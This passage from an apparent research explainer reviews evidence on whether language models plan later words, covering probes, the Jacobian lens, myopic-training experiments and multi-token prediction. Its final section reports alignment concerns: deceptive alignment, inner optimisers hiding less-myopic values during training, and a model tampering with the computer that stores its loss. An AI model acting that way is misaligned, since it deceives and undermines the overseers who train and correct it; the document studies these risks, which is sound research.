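In the story by the pond, a probe can predict the animal from a hidden state that the model may not need when it writes the animal. By the end of the prompt, attention has brought information about the pond into the last hidden state, where it may help the model begin its reply. A probe trained on hundreds of stories learns that ponds go with ducks, so it can use this information to predict "duck". When the model later reaches the place for an animal, it can attend to "pond" in the opening sentence again.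 If researchers replace the last hidden state with one from a story set in a forest, the probe's prediction will change, but the model may still write "duck".

The probe succeeds here partly because the text is predictable and partly because the probe itself supplies the link between ponds and ducks. A small probe reduces the second problem but doesn't remove it, since even a linear probe can learn to treat "pond" as evidence for "duck".

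A probe may also read information that attention has gathered but the model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier research showing that this happens. Rhyming couplets may be another example. *Where's the Plan?* reports that probes could decode the coming rhyme in all three model families tested, but that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on it.

### Reading a state by its effect on later words

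An ordinary probe learns which hidden states tend to occur before which words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, introduced the Jacobian lens, which instead estimates how much a hidden state tends to raise or lower the model's chance of producing each token, either immediately or later in the text.

To build it, the researchers consider a tiny change to one hidden state and calculate how much this would alter the last-layer hidden states at the same position and at all later ones. The result is a table of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They average it over many positions and 1,000 texts:

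J = average of ∂h′/∂h

Here h is a hidden state at the chosen layer, and h′ is a last-layer hidden state at the same position or a later one. To read a particular state, the method multiplies it by J and converts the result into token scores as the model does for a last-layer state. These scores rank the whole vocabulary. Each layer has its own J, which is used for every text.

The averaging is meant to separate the model's general tendency to say a word from how it uses that word in one particular text. According to the paper, the highly ranked words form a small shared store that many of the model's computations can draw on, similar to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought.

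The lens has an advantage over a trained probe for studying planning because it is derived from the model's own computation, not from pairs of hidden states and later words. A high rank therefore means that states of this kind tend to promote the word. The paper contrasts this with the tuned lens, an older tool trained to match the model's output. On problems with unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the answer and miss those steps.

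But an effect found on average may be absent in a particular case. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" ranked highly whatever the task. When the researchers replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French", the model named French as the language and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. Yet when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, which suggests that this task did not depend on the representation they had replaced.

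The lens can also pick up later words by association. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words from one category, such as animals. After the first few words, nearly all the others ranked among the top 25 at some layer, including those the model had not yet reached. The model hadn't planned these words, since the researchers had written the list. The first few words evidently identified the category, which was enough to make the rest rank highly.

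The tool can identify only concepts that have a single token. Its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and some of its readings in later layers make no sense to the researchers. Because it averages over all later positions, it doesn't show when a word is due to appear.

The paper does include one example of a word planned ahead. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model answered "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. The researchers then measured how strongly the hidden states represented "fight" and "light", and swapped the two values, leaving the rest of each state unchanged. The model then ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

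This shows much more than decoding does, because changing the representation of the rhyme also changed an earlier word. But the result comes from a single couplet, and the earlier word is immediately before the rhyme. The researchers also swapped the representations at every position, so the result doesn't show whether the model had stored "fight" at the line break or represented it again at each word. Their larger experiment, with 50 questions, tests unstated facts rather than planned words. For example, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", but swapping the representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changes the answer to "6". Such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

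## Measuring what is lost when a model cannot prepare for later tokens

Probes and swaps on a trained model can reveal information about a later word in a hidden state, but not why training put it there. To study the training itself, Wu and colleagues trained one model normally and another in a way that didn't reward preparing for later tokens, then compared how well the two predicted text. If the second model does much worse, preparation must have helped the first, which is evidence of pre-caching. If it does almost as well, breadcrumbs may be enough.

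### Where the incentive to prepare comes from

Training adjusts a model by following the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each parameter. A transformer uses the same parameters θ at every position. To separate their effects, Wu and colleagues imagine that each position has its own copy, from θ₁ to θₙ. The loss at position j then depends only on the copies θ₁ to θⱼ, since attention never looks ahead. If all the copies have the same value, as in a real model, the gradient is a sum over pairs of positions:

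∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, for all j ≥ i

Each term gives the effect of the computation at position i on the prediction at position j. With three positions there are six terms:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at position 1 | Present | Later | Later |
| Computation at position 2 | None | Present | Later |
| Computation at position 3 | None | None | Present |

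The diagonal terms, where i = j, train the computation at each position to predict the next token, while the off-diagonal terms, where j is greater than i, train it to help with later predictions. In the carrot couplet, one off-diagonal term connects the computation at the line break with the prediction of "rabbit". If a different computation at the line break would have made "rabbit" easier to predict, this term pushes the parameters towards that computation, even if the change doesn't improve the prediction of "His".

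A sequence of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones. Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient at saved stages in the training of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. The diagonal part was consistently larger, even though it has far fewer terms.

### Training a model only for the present

Myopic training removes the off-diagonal terms. The model still reads earlier hidden states, but training treats them as fixed, so the error at a later token cannot change how earlier positions produce them. It can still change how the later position reads them, because Wu and colleagues count the weights that do the reading as part of the later position's computation. A myopic model can therefore learn to use context, but training does not teach it to compute information at one position for use at later ones.

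Formally, parameters φ are myopic if

φ = the θ that minimises Σᵢ ℓᵢ(φ, …, φ, θ)

Inside the brackets, the last entry is the parameters used at position i, and the others are those used at earlier positions. The condition means that when every earlier position uses φ, no other parameters at the current position would give a lower loss, summed over all positions, than φ does. The earlier parameters have to stay fixed because, if θ appeared in every entry, minimising the sum would also adjust the earlier positions to benefit later ones, as ordinary training does.

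Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training finds the best myopic model if the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped and depends more strongly on the present computation than on the past. The loss of a real language model isn't bowl-shaped, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee this result.

The myopia gap is the difference between the lowest loss that any myopic model can reach and the lowest loss without that restriction:

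myopia gap = L(best myopic model) − L(best model) ≥ 0

The breadcrumbs hypothesis says that this gap is small. For a particular trained model with parameters θ*, the paper defines a second quantity, the local myopia bonus:

bonus(θ*) = the maximum over θ of Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ)]

This is how much the model's current predictions could improve if it kept its usual past but no longer had to prepare for later tokens. To estimate it, the team trains a second network that takes its information about earlier tokens from the frozen original model's hidden states. No later position reads the second network's hidden states, so preparing for later tokens would not improve its predictions.

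### A task that rewards preparation

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built an artificial task. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It must output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

When the switch is off, the model only has to copy the current number. When it is on, the model has to add up the sines of the previous ten numbers, each multiplied by 10. It never needs sin(10xₙ) at position n, but it may need it at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer could approach the task in two ways:

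| | Pre-caching | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Compute sin(10xₙ) and store it | Compute nothing |
| Layer 2, attention | Read the ten stored sines | Read the ten previous numbers |
| Layer 2, feedforward network | Add up the sines, or copy xₙ | Compute ten sines and add them up, or copy xₙ |

Brute force leaves far more work for the last step. The team trained two-layer models on 30 million sequences and obtained these losses, which they divided by p:

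| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

At p = 1, the myopic model's loss was about 170 times the normal model's, and no better than the 1.26 a model would get by always predicting zero. Normal training produced preparation even when it was seldom useful. At p = 0.01, there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions uses a given sine, yet the normally trained model still did far better than the myopic one.

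The normal model's hidden states matched the pre-caching algorithm. After layer 1, a linear probe could read sin(10xₙ) but none of the earlier sines. After layer 2, it could also read the sines for the previous ten numbers. The probe could not have computed sin(10xₙ) from xₙ, because the two have almost no linear relationship (their correlation is below 10⁻²⁰).

So training can produce pre-caching even when each loss concerns only the present output. The experiment is weaker evidence about language, because the team designed the task so that a small network would struggle without preparation. A wider network might compute the ten sines without preparing, which would shrink the gap on the same task. The model also doesn't forecast anything here, since it processes a number it has already received and stores the result. A large myopia gap is therefore not in itself evidence that a model plans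 what it will write.

### GPT-2 with and without preparation

For natural language, Wu and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million parameters. They trained each version from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens from MS MARCO, a dataset for machine reading. They also trained a version that could not see earlier positions at all. The losses are averages per token on held-out text:

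| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic, reading the normal model's past | 3.26 |
| No view of earlier positions | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 3.40 − 3.28 = 0.12. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, this gap means the normal model gives the right token about 13% more probability, on geometric average. The local myopia bonus is 3.28 − 3.26 = 0.02.

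Measured against the last version, seeing earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 (5.33 − 3.28) under normal training and by 1.93 (5.33 − 3.40) under myopic training. The myopic model thus keeps 1.93/2.05, or about 94%, of the benefit of context without any incentive to prepare. This result is the main evidence for breadcrumbs in small language models.

The way loss varies with position also suggests pre-caching. The team ran both models on a sample of 100,000 tokens from books. The myopic model did better at the beginning of a sequence, where there is little past to draw on, and then quickly fell behind. Breadcrumbs alone wouldn't explain why the normal model did worse at the start. If the normal model uses some of its computation to prepare for later tokens, it should do slightly worse at first and better later, as it did.

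Both estimates depend on how well training worked, because the definitions refer to the best possible models and the experiment compares the models that training produced. If myopic training is harder to optimise, the measured gap will be too large. The bonus is more likely to be too small, since a better-trained second network could only increase it. The paper reports one loss for each version and no range over repeated runs, so a difference of 0.02 is hard to interpret. The runs were also short, at about 290 million tokens, compared with the 2.5 billion or so suggested for a model of this size by the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Longer training might have produced more preparation.

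### Larger models and harder calculations

Wu and colleagues then trained eight models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each one on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens, once normally and once myopically. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in loss between the two versions grew with model size. They conclude that pre-caching becomes more important with scale and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

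This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 comparison. The dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch, so every run started from a checkpoint that had already gone through normal training. Myopic training doesn't reward the preparation such a model has learned, but it may not erase it, and then the measured gap would be too small. The gap could also be too large, because the myopic version has only a short time to find a new way of working, while the normal version continues as before. A larger model may also have more to relearn.

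The larger models also trained with fewer sequences per update. The 2.8-billion-parameter model used 64 and the 70-million-parameter model used 512, so the larger model had eight times as many updates on the same data. This gave myopic training more opportunity to move it away from its starting point. Both versions of each model had the same settings, so the comparison at any one size is fair, but the trend across sizes could partly reflect the number of updates.

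The effect of myopic training was much larger in multiplication. The team trained the small GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 10 million problems with numbers of up to eight digits, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. When one number had three digits or fewer, the normal and myopic models were both almost always correct. When a four-digit number was multiplied by an eight-digit one, the normal model got 99% of the answers right and the myopic model got 26%. Both failed at multiplying two eight-digit numbers.

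Wu and colleagues also trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. Predicting the padding takes almost no computation, so a model could use those positions to work on the multiplication. The normal model did better with the longer padding, and got 99% of problems with two five-digit numbers right. The myopic model's accuracy on such problems fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues explain that its training did not reward calculating during the padding, while the longer input made it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

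They suggest that keeping a model from preparing for later tokens could be useful for safety. The model would be easier to understand if everything it computed directly helped predict the next token, and it might be unable to do hidden computation on tokens that look empty. By their figures, though, such a model would be much worse at some calculations.

### What a small gap can hide

A small gap shows that a model could do nearly as well without preparation, but a normally trained model may still prepare. Wu and colleagues make this point by splitting the gap into two changes in loss that result from removing preparation. The bonus is the change from better present predictions, which is zero or negative. The malus, or penalty, is the change from worse later predictions, which is zero or positive. The gap is the sum of the two.

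Suppose giving up preparation lowers the loss on present tokens by 0.50 and raises it on later tokens by 0.62. The gap is 0.12, the same as if the figures were 0.01 and 0.13, even though the model devotes substantial resources to preparation in the first case and very little in the second.

The local myopia bonus helps to distinguish these cases. Its value of 0.02 suggests that GPT-2 gives up little accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones. But the bonus measures the accuracy lost to preparation, and a model with spare computation may prepare a good deal without losing any. For instance, a position that predicts an obvious comma could use its remaining layers to prepare for later tokens.

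Averaging over tokens is a more serious limitation for studying planning. Suppose one token in a thousand is a rhyme word, and without preparation its probability falls from 50% to 7%. The loss on that token rises by about 2, but the average loss rises by only 0.002, a sixtieth of GPT-2's gap. A model could plan every rhyme it writes and the experiment would probably not detect it, particularly in a dataset of ordinary prose. The whole gap of 0.12 could also come from one token in twenty. The loss on those tokens would then rise by 2.4 on average, equivalent to each token's probability falling to about a tenth of what it was.

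The multiplication results show that preparation can matter a lot in one kind of text even if it matters little on average. To learn about planning in verse, researchers would have to compare the two kinds of training on couplets and report the loss at the rhyme words separately.

The 64-token sequences are also a limitation. They are long enough for a couplet but too short for a long proof or a program, where a model might benefit from preparing something hundreds of tokens ahead. Even in short texts, a small gap wouldn't rule out planning, because a representation of a later word may also help the model predict the current one, as "accountant" does with "an".

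### Repeating the experiment on small models

No myopic-training experiment larger than the Pythia runs seems to have appeared by December 2026. The main later use of the method is in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, where Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained four-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, again with sequences of 64 tokens. Over ten runs, the average loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap in GPT-2, although these models are much smaller.

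Part of the difference may come from the method. Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradient one step later than Wu and colleagues did, after the weights that prepare earlier hidden states for attention. Errors at later tokens therefore couldn't train those weights to read the past, and they learned only from how each position attends to itself. Some of the extra loss may arise because the model reads the context poorly, rather than from a lack of preparation. The two studies also differ in the number of layers and the type of text, so their results can't show how the gap changes with model size.

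One of the artificial tasks shows what kind of preparation a myopic model lacks. The model sees ten random tokens and must then output the token that most often came after "A". The natural solution takes two layers of attention. In the first, each position records whether the token before it was "A". In the second, the model looks up the positions that recorded an "A". Myopic training does not reward this record because it doesn't help predict another random token. Normal models were right 99% of the time and myopic ones 76%.

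On the stories, by contrast, probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in both kinds of model. Rofin and colleagues conclude that a model can learn simple syntax without pre-caching. They also point out that even with myopic training, a feature can appear before it is useful. Because all positions share parameters, a model that learns to compute a feature where it helps immediately may also compute it elsewhere, which they call circuit sharing.

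Retraining a large model is expensive, so they tested Google's Gemma 2 2B indirectly. They removed each of about 14,600 features in turn and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later predictions. A feature with mostly delayed effects is a candidate for pre-caching. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens several places ahead and found that it relied less on features with delayed effects than on features with immediate effects. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

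This result is reasonable evidence about the typical feature. But the linear map is a kind of probe, so it doesn't show which features the model uses to produce later tokens. A correlation over thousands of features can also miss a few that matter only in verse. The features with the most delayed effects were mostly about program code, such as class definitions and control flow. This is further evidence that preparation occurs mostly in certain kinds of text.

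### Giving preparation and prediction separate room

Larger experiments have tested whether preparing for later tokens and predicting the next one interfere with each other. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, split the gradient into present and later parts as Wu and colleagues did, but keep both. They add an extra slot after every token. The token's own slot holds information that all later positions can read, while the extra slot is used to predict the next token and can no longer be read after 64 tokens. If preparation and prediction compete for space in a hidden state, this separation should lower the loss.

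The extra slot lowered the loss at all five model sizes that Monea and colleagues trained, with contexts of 4,096 tokens. The improvement grew from 0.042 at 53 million parameters to 0.068 at 1.7 billion, and they expect the trend to continue in larger models. However, the slot also gives the model more computation. In a control version that used the same slot for both preparing and predicting, the loss fell by 0.021 at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest. That leaves an improvement of about 0.02 at each size from the separation itself. By this measure, the conflict between preparing and predicting is real but small, and it doesn't grow with scale.

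Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, also gave the two jobs separate weights, without adding computation. This lowered the loss by 0.027 in a model with 92 million parameters (not counting the tables that convert tokens to numbers). A redesign that let every prediction layer read the final stored state brought the total reduction to 0.064.

Separating the jobs also let Kim examine what the model stored for later use. The stored states predicted the next token only about as well as two-word statistics, but they contained a clear record of the previous token. Later positions used this record to find earlier occurrences of a phrase and copy what came next. Like the stored sines, the record helps with later predictions without representing a future word.

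Researchers can also reward anticipation directly. In *LightMTP* (2026), Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues trained models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict their own later hidden states as well as the next token. They compared these with models trained by other methods to predict several tokens at once. They measured an "anticipation cost", which is how much next-token quality fell for each unit of improvement in how well a probe could read later tokens. More anticipation eventually made next-token prediction worse, although one version of their method gained some anticipation with almost no loss in next-token quality.

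The extra anticipation helped in Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Models with ordinary training solved 46% of puzzles with new targets, the best version of the new method solved 57%, and an older method that predicts eight tokens at once solved 59%. The off-diagonal terms of ordinary training reward preparation, but in this task they evidently produced less of it than the models could have used.

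## Working out which kinds of lookahead training rewards

A model can prepare for later text by storing information that will help predict it, or by choosing words that lead to more predictable text. Pretraining can reward only the first, because the training text is already written.

### Why fixed text cannot reward steering

Suppose a sentence continues with word A in half of the training texts and with word B in the other half. The stock phrase that follows A has a total loss of 1, and the unusual name that follows B has a total loss of 5. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on this token. If it gives A a probability of 0.9 instead, its average loss on this token rises to 1.20. The average loss on the words that follow stays at 3, because B still appears in half of the texts.

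If the model were writing the text, the same shift towards A would lower the later loss from 3 to 1.4. This doesn't happen in pretraining, because a position can affect a later loss only through the hidden states that later positions attend to. The gradient can therefore improve what those states contain, but it cannot train the model to choose words that lead to text that is easier to predict.

janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, calls this kind of training "consequence-blind". (janus is a pseudonym, and GPT-4 drafted most of the post, which its human author endorsed as accurate.) The post separates consequence-blindness from two other kinds of short-sightedness that pretraining does not produce. A pretrained model may still compute things about the future, and it may give up some accuracy on an easy token to prepare for a hard one.

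Caspar Oesterheld, in a comment on janus's post, describes a small model that shows the difference. One network summarises an input x. A second network predicts z₁ from the summary, and a third predicts z₂ from the summary and the true z₁. Training adjusts the summary to improve both predictions, so if the summary has limited capacity, it may keep information that helps predict z₂ and leave out some that would help predict z₁. But the third network never receives the second network's guess during training, so the second network isn't rewarded for predicting a z₁ that would make z₂ easier to predict.

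Abram Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, made a similar argument about supervised learning in general. If a network did slightly worse on one example in a way that made a later example much easier, the gradient from the later example would strengthen the parts that took advantage of the easy example, but not specifically the parts that had made it easy. Demski allows an exception if the same parts happen to do both, but considers that situation fragile.

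The argument assumes that the training text does not depend on the model, and janus warns that this assumption fails when developers train models on AI-generated text. Within one training run, the gradient is still computed with such text held fixed, so the calculation above holds. But if developers repeatedly trained new models on the output of earlier ones, a habit of writing predictable text could carry over and grow.

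### Predicting writers who plan

A purely myopic objective can still reward a model for representing later words, because the people who wrote the training text often knew what was coming. Someone who writes "an" before "accountant" has usually chosen the noun already. If an article is certain to come next, a model can predict which one by estimating the noun:

P("an") = Σ P(noun) × P("an" given that noun), summed over all nouns

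If the model gives "accountant" a probability of 0.7 and "bookkeeper" 0.3, it should give "an" a probability of 0.7. A poor estimate of the noun raises the loss on the article, so training could teach the model to represent the noun even without the off-diagonal terms. The same holds for the carrot couplet if a human poet chose "rabbit" before "starving", because a good guess at the rhyme then helps the model predict "starving" when it comes up.

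Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove a general version of this point. They compare next-token predictors with models that give a score to each complete text, and show that the two can represent exactly the same probabilities. The next-token predictor's score for a token y after the text s has to be

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

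where r is the token's own contribution to the score of the whole text, and V is a kind of soft maximum over the scores of every possible continuation. Correct next-token scores therefore already take the future into account, and Blondel and colleagues conclude that next-token predictors have the capacity to look ahead.

The theorem is about probabilities, not how a model computes them. A model that had memorised how often "an" follows "financial records is" would give the right probability without representing "accountant". Blondel and colleagues also acknowledge that their result leaves out the difficulty of learning V, which a model has to estimate from the past alone. They checked the theory on models small enough to allow summing over every possible text.

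### Four combinations of pre-caching and planning

Training can reward a representation of a later word just for helping to predict the next token, so planning doesn't require pre-caching. Pre-caching doesn't require planning either, and the table gives an example of each combination. An example counts as planning if it meets Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions, which require a representation of the later word to help cause both that word and earlier words that suit it.

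| | Pre-caching | No pre-caching |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | At the line break, a model represents "rabbit". This does not help to predict "His", but it later leads the model to write "starving" and then "rabbit". | At "is", a model represents "accountant", which immediately helps it to predict "an". |
| No planning | A model computes the sine of a number it has just read and stores it for a later sum. | A model continues 0, 2, 4, 6 by adding two to the last number. |

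janus gives a more natural example of pre-caching without planning. Models retrieve facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower as soon as they read its name, although the next word is almost certainly "is". Some texts continue with "in Paris", though, so this could also be a case of the circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues described.

A myopia gap can help distinguish the two columns, but not the two rows. A stored rhyme and a stored sine can both widen the gap, and planning of the "accountant" kind need not widen it. Even a myopically trained model could plan a whole line of verse by recomputing "rabbit" at each position where that guess helps predict the next word.

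janus also mentions informal experiments with four normal and four myopic models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The cost of myopic training was minimal in the smallest model and grew with size, which agrees with the trend that Wu and colleagues found. The post gives no figures and asks readers not to treat the runs as strong evidence.

### When training misses a useful plan

Even if looking ahead would lower the loss, a model may not learn to do it in training. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trace one such failure to teacher forcing, the standard practice of giving the model the correct earlier tokens at every step of training.

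Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this problem from the more familiar criticism that small errors accumulate as a model writes. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer contains a mistake about 87% of the time. But that calculation assumes the model has learned to predict each next token well, and they argue that teacher forcing prevents this on some tasks.

Their test uses a "path-star" graph, in which several separate paths lead out from one central node. The model sees a shuffled list of edges, the start and the goal, and must write the path between them. For example, if the edges are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, the start is 3 and the goal is 0, the answer is 3, 6, 0. The only difficult step is choosing between 6 and 7, and it becomes easy if the model works backwards from the goal, because the only edge into 0 comes from 6.

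With teacher forcing, the model sees the correct 6 before it has to predict 0, so it can look up the edge that starts at 6. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can easily predict every node after the first, and those predictions no longer train it to trace the path back from the goal.

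The model must then learn the whole method from the training signal on the first node. On a long path, it must chain several backward steps, and one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations, and training gives almost no reward for partial progress.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 graphs until the models made no errors on the training data. On new graphs of the same shape, the models were right about as often as random guessing would be. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed the path from that node to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

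Two changes to the training support the explanation. When the models had to write the path from goal to start, they learned the task much better, so they could learn the backward method. The team also replaced the correct earlier nodes with a dummy token. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but on some easier graphs, models also solved new examples and learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

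Blondel and colleagues reply that the failure comes from the difficulty of reaching the objective's minimum, not from the objective itself. The two positions are compatible. A model that traces the path backwards would have the lowest expected loss, but training reaches a different solution. A year after the original experiment, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) still listed as an open question whether models of the usual kind can learn the task through teacher forcing, and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again found chance-level performance.

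Ordinary text may contain similar shortcuts. Given "His hunger was like a starving", a model can predict "rabbit" without having planned it. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) makes this argument for a simpler task, in which a model writes two siblings and then their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first, but a model given the first sibling can learn to predict the second directly from it.

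Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same mechanism makes models write stories with contrived endings, though they admit this is hard to test. The path-star graph is an extreme case because only one token per answer rewards looking ahead. Ordinary text gives a language model many more chances to learn to look ahead, because articles, verb forms and adjectives can depend on later words.

### Predicting several tokens at once

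Developers can reward lookahead more directly by training a model to predict several later tokens from each position. In the version that Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, studied, the shared layers feed k separate outputs, one for each of the next k tokens, and the loss is the average over all of them:

L = −(1/k) × [log p₁(next token) + … + log pₖ(token k places ahead)]

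When the model generates text, it uses only the output for the next token, so any improvement must come from what the shared layers have learned.

On path-star graphs with two paths of five nodes, ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 training examples. Huang and colleagues then used trees that branch at every node, so that seeing the previous node is no longer enough to determine the next one. Ordinary training now improved with more data, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, so its advantage doesn't come only from removing the shortcut.

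The benefit varied widely between tasks. In 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds, accuracy rose from 10% with ordinary training to 28% with two tokens and 87% with seven. In Countdown, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

In the tiny graph with the answer 3, 6, 0, when the model is about to write 6, the token two places ahead is the goal, 0, which the prompt has already named. The extra output therefore trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer only has to find the edge that leads there. In ordinary training, the first layer's gradient passes through an untrained second layer, and Huang and colleagues prove that this pushes the first layer's attention away from the goal. The proof covers a simplified two-layer model, but the researchers saw a similar attention pattern in a standard eight-layer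 model.

Multi-token training can also make a model worse at predicting the next token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports significant declines with three such methods in models trained on stories. The paper's alternative, which trains a model to predict its own next hidden state, solved nearly all path-star graphs.

Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Next, Nemotron 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash among the models whose developers use multi-token prediction. If training directly scored a hidden state on predicting the token two places ahead, we should expect a probe to find that token there, so finding it is little evidence of pre-caching. Multi-token training still uses fixed text, so it does not reward steering either.

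### Rewarding replies that the model wrote itself

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Each word the model writes affects the words that follow, so training can reward an early word for making a good ending easier to reach. Demski sees this as the main difference from supervised learning, which credits a good result only to the step that produced it.

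Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model, often the version from before reinforcement learning. Blondel and colleagues give the known formula for the ideal result:

p(reply) ∝ p_ref(reply) × exp(R(reply))

Here p_ref is the reference model's probability and R is the reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the reference model starts half of its replies with A and half with B, and succeeds 80% of the time after A and 20% of the time after B. The formula raises the probability of A from 50% to 64%, even though A and B were equally likely next words under the reference model.

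A model rewarded for rhyming might learn to end its first lines on words with many rhymes. That would be steering but not necessarily planning, because the reward depends only on the text, and the model could learn the habit without representing any particular rhyme in advance.

Reinforcement learning can also improve answers without adding hidden lookahead. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a model that sometimes answers a problem at once and sometimes writes out its steps. The immediate answers are right about half the time. Training then continues on the replies that earned a reward. The paper shows that the first round of this training is equivalent to next-token prediction on the same two kinds of reply in different proportions. The kind that succeeds more often becomes more common. If replies with written steps succeed more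 often, the model improves by writing out its steps more often.

### Whether later training strengthens planning

Dong and colleagues' probes predicted the length of a reply better in chat models than in base models. Later training may have strengthened planning, or chat models may simply write more uniform replies, which are easier to predict with or without a plan. A fairer test would run the same model on identical text before and after reinforcement learning, then change its representation of a later word to see whether that representation has more effect after training.

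Predictability can also change within a single reply, without any training. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two chat models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to guess the heights of random people 60 times in a row. They then fitted linear models to predict later guesses from the hidden states. When predicting eight tokens ahead, the linear models explained more of the variance as the list grew, reaching nearly 80% for Llama and almost 100% for Qwen.

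Yan and colleagues explain this with a theory of shifting plans. A human prompt differs slightly from the text a model would write, so the model's plan for continuing is at first uncertain and based on general expectations. As the model's own output fills the context, the plan becomes more certain and stays stable.

The rise in predictability has simpler explanations than planning. The models always chose the most likely token, which often leads to repetitive lists, and these are easy to predict without a plan. Each fit also used thousands of hidden-state values but only 69 sequences, so a close fit may partly reflect chance.

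In the second experiment, the models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and continued the list. Their first numbers were often too low, but later ones moved close to the true average. Yan and colleagues then had the models continue their own lists, expecting a smaller initial error. Llama's initial error clearly shrank at three of the seven tested averages but grew at two. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was statistically significant. The experiment measured only the output, so it can't show whether a plan inside the model had changed. Both models had already been through chat training, and the study did not compare them with earlier versions.

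### Short-sighted training and short-sighted models

Alignment researchers became interested in myopia because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. A model whose goals concerned only its present answer would have no obvious reason to do this. Demski credits the term "myopia" to Evan Hubinger and connects it with "stop-gradients", which block training from improving a score through certain routes, as Wu and colleagues' myopic training literally does.

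Demski does not claim that such training guarantees a short-sighted model. Training might produce an inner optimiser, a part of the network that pursues its own goal. It could give short-sighted answers throughout training "while internally having less-myopic values". The gradient depends on the answers, so it would not penalise those values as long as the answers stayed good.

In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai worries that a model trained only to give accurate answers might come to value a low recorded loss, and that a sufficiently capable one might then tamper with the computer that stores the record. Another commenter finds this unlikely, because such a goal requires a detailed model of the machine, and expects training to favour simpler goals.

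janus adds that a consequence-blind predictor can still write text that pursues long-term aims. If it accurately predicts what an ambitious person would do next, its output will include steps towards power, even if the predictor itself has no use for power. For someone who lets the model act on its own output, this distinction may offer little comfort.

The training signal alone cannot show whether a model represents later words. In the accountant sentence, a signal that concerns only "an" can teach one model to represent "accountant" and another to rely on memorised phrases. janus writes that it would be "a huge success" to verify that a model's internal computation is myopic, but does not know how to do so. A more modest step is to find one representation of a later word, change it, and see what the model writes.

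## Changing the planned word and finding where it is stored

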